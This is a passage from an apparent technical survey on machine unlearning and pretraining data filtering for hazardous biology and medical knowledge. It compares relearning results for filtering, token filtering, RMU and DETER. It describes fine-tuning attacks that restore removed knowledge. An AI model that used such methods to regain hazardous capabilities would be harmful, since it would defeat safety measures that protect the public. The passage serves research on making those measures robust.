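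The remedy is to give a retrained model the same extra training, as *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) does in its definition of the problem. Suppose the unlearned model rises from 30% to 62% and the retrained model from 30% to 50%. Only the difference between their gains, 12 percentage points, is evidence of remaining knowledge. Without the retrained model for comparison, the auditor might attribute all 32 points to failed unlearning.

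What a recovery shows depends on the extra training data. *BLUR* (2025) finds that even loosely related text can bring back some removed knowledge, and that text with more overlap brings back more. *BLADE* (2026) trains unlearned models for one pass on the forget set itself and reports that both methods it examines perform worse afterward. This result is relevant to misuse but provides little evidence about deletion, because any model can learn facts from text that states them.

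Further training sometimes restores little of the removed knowledge. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes an experiment in which five topics were removed from a model. After 1,000 steps of training on two of them, the model answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. In a test within a single topic, training on ten questions restored the answer to one of the ten others. These results are encouraging for the method, but the samples are small, and the results cover only the kinds of extra training that the researchers tried.

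### Filtering the data before training

Removing knowledge from a trained model is hard, so a developer might prefer to keep it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Their simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A second version used a classifier to restore harmless documents that the first filter had removed from the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

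This approach avoids the ranking problem because the developer doesn't need to know which document taught which fact. Removing too many documents is acceptable if the model remains useful. The missing material was also hard to teach to the filtered models. After 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant papers, they still did worse on exam questions than the unfiltered model had before any such training. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the project, notes that all the models did improve, and that the researchers do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. The filtered models could also use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

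Filtering still relies on a guess about what a model will learn from the remaining text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) makes this point about medical knowledge, which overlaps with biology that a developer may want to keep. In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi compared several approaches in models with up to a billion weights. Document filtering removed the documents that were most strongly medical, up to 20% of all tokens. Token filtering, the method of *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), hides individual medical words and keeps the rest of the document. DETER filters documents and also takes a gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps.

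The table gives results for the largest models. The loss columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at predicting correct exam answers. The last column shows how much medical text from PubMed each model needed before it could predict such text as well as the unfiltered model.

| Method | Extra loss, biology | Extra loss, medicine | PubMed tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.44 | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
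| Token filtering | 1.01 | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 1.13 | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | 0.59 | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

The model treated with RMU was the worst at medicine before the extra training, yet it caught up almost as quickly as the model with filtering alone. Low scores on a fixed set of questions are therefore a poor guide to how easily a model will regain knowledge.

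The 0.10 million tokens for filtering are far fewer than the 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' test, but the two tests use different criteria. A model can probably get better at predicting medical abstracts by learning their vocabulary and style, which would not be enough to answer exam questions about virology. Glarou and Jaggi's own results are consistent with this. On medical exam questions, DETER still had an advantage over plain filtering after a much longer attack, but its advantage over token filtering had disappeared.

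DETER's resistance also shows how much removing knowledge can differ from deleting documents. A model trained from scratch on filtered data is the retraining reference for the documents that the filter removed. DETER needed 20 times as much medical text as that model to catch up, so its behaviour differs from the reference, and it gained this resistance by training on some of the removed documents. A developer who wants to make hazardous knowledge difficult to acquire may reasonably prefer DETER. But it would be the wrong response to a patient who asked a company to stop using their record, because the company would have to keep the record and train on it again.
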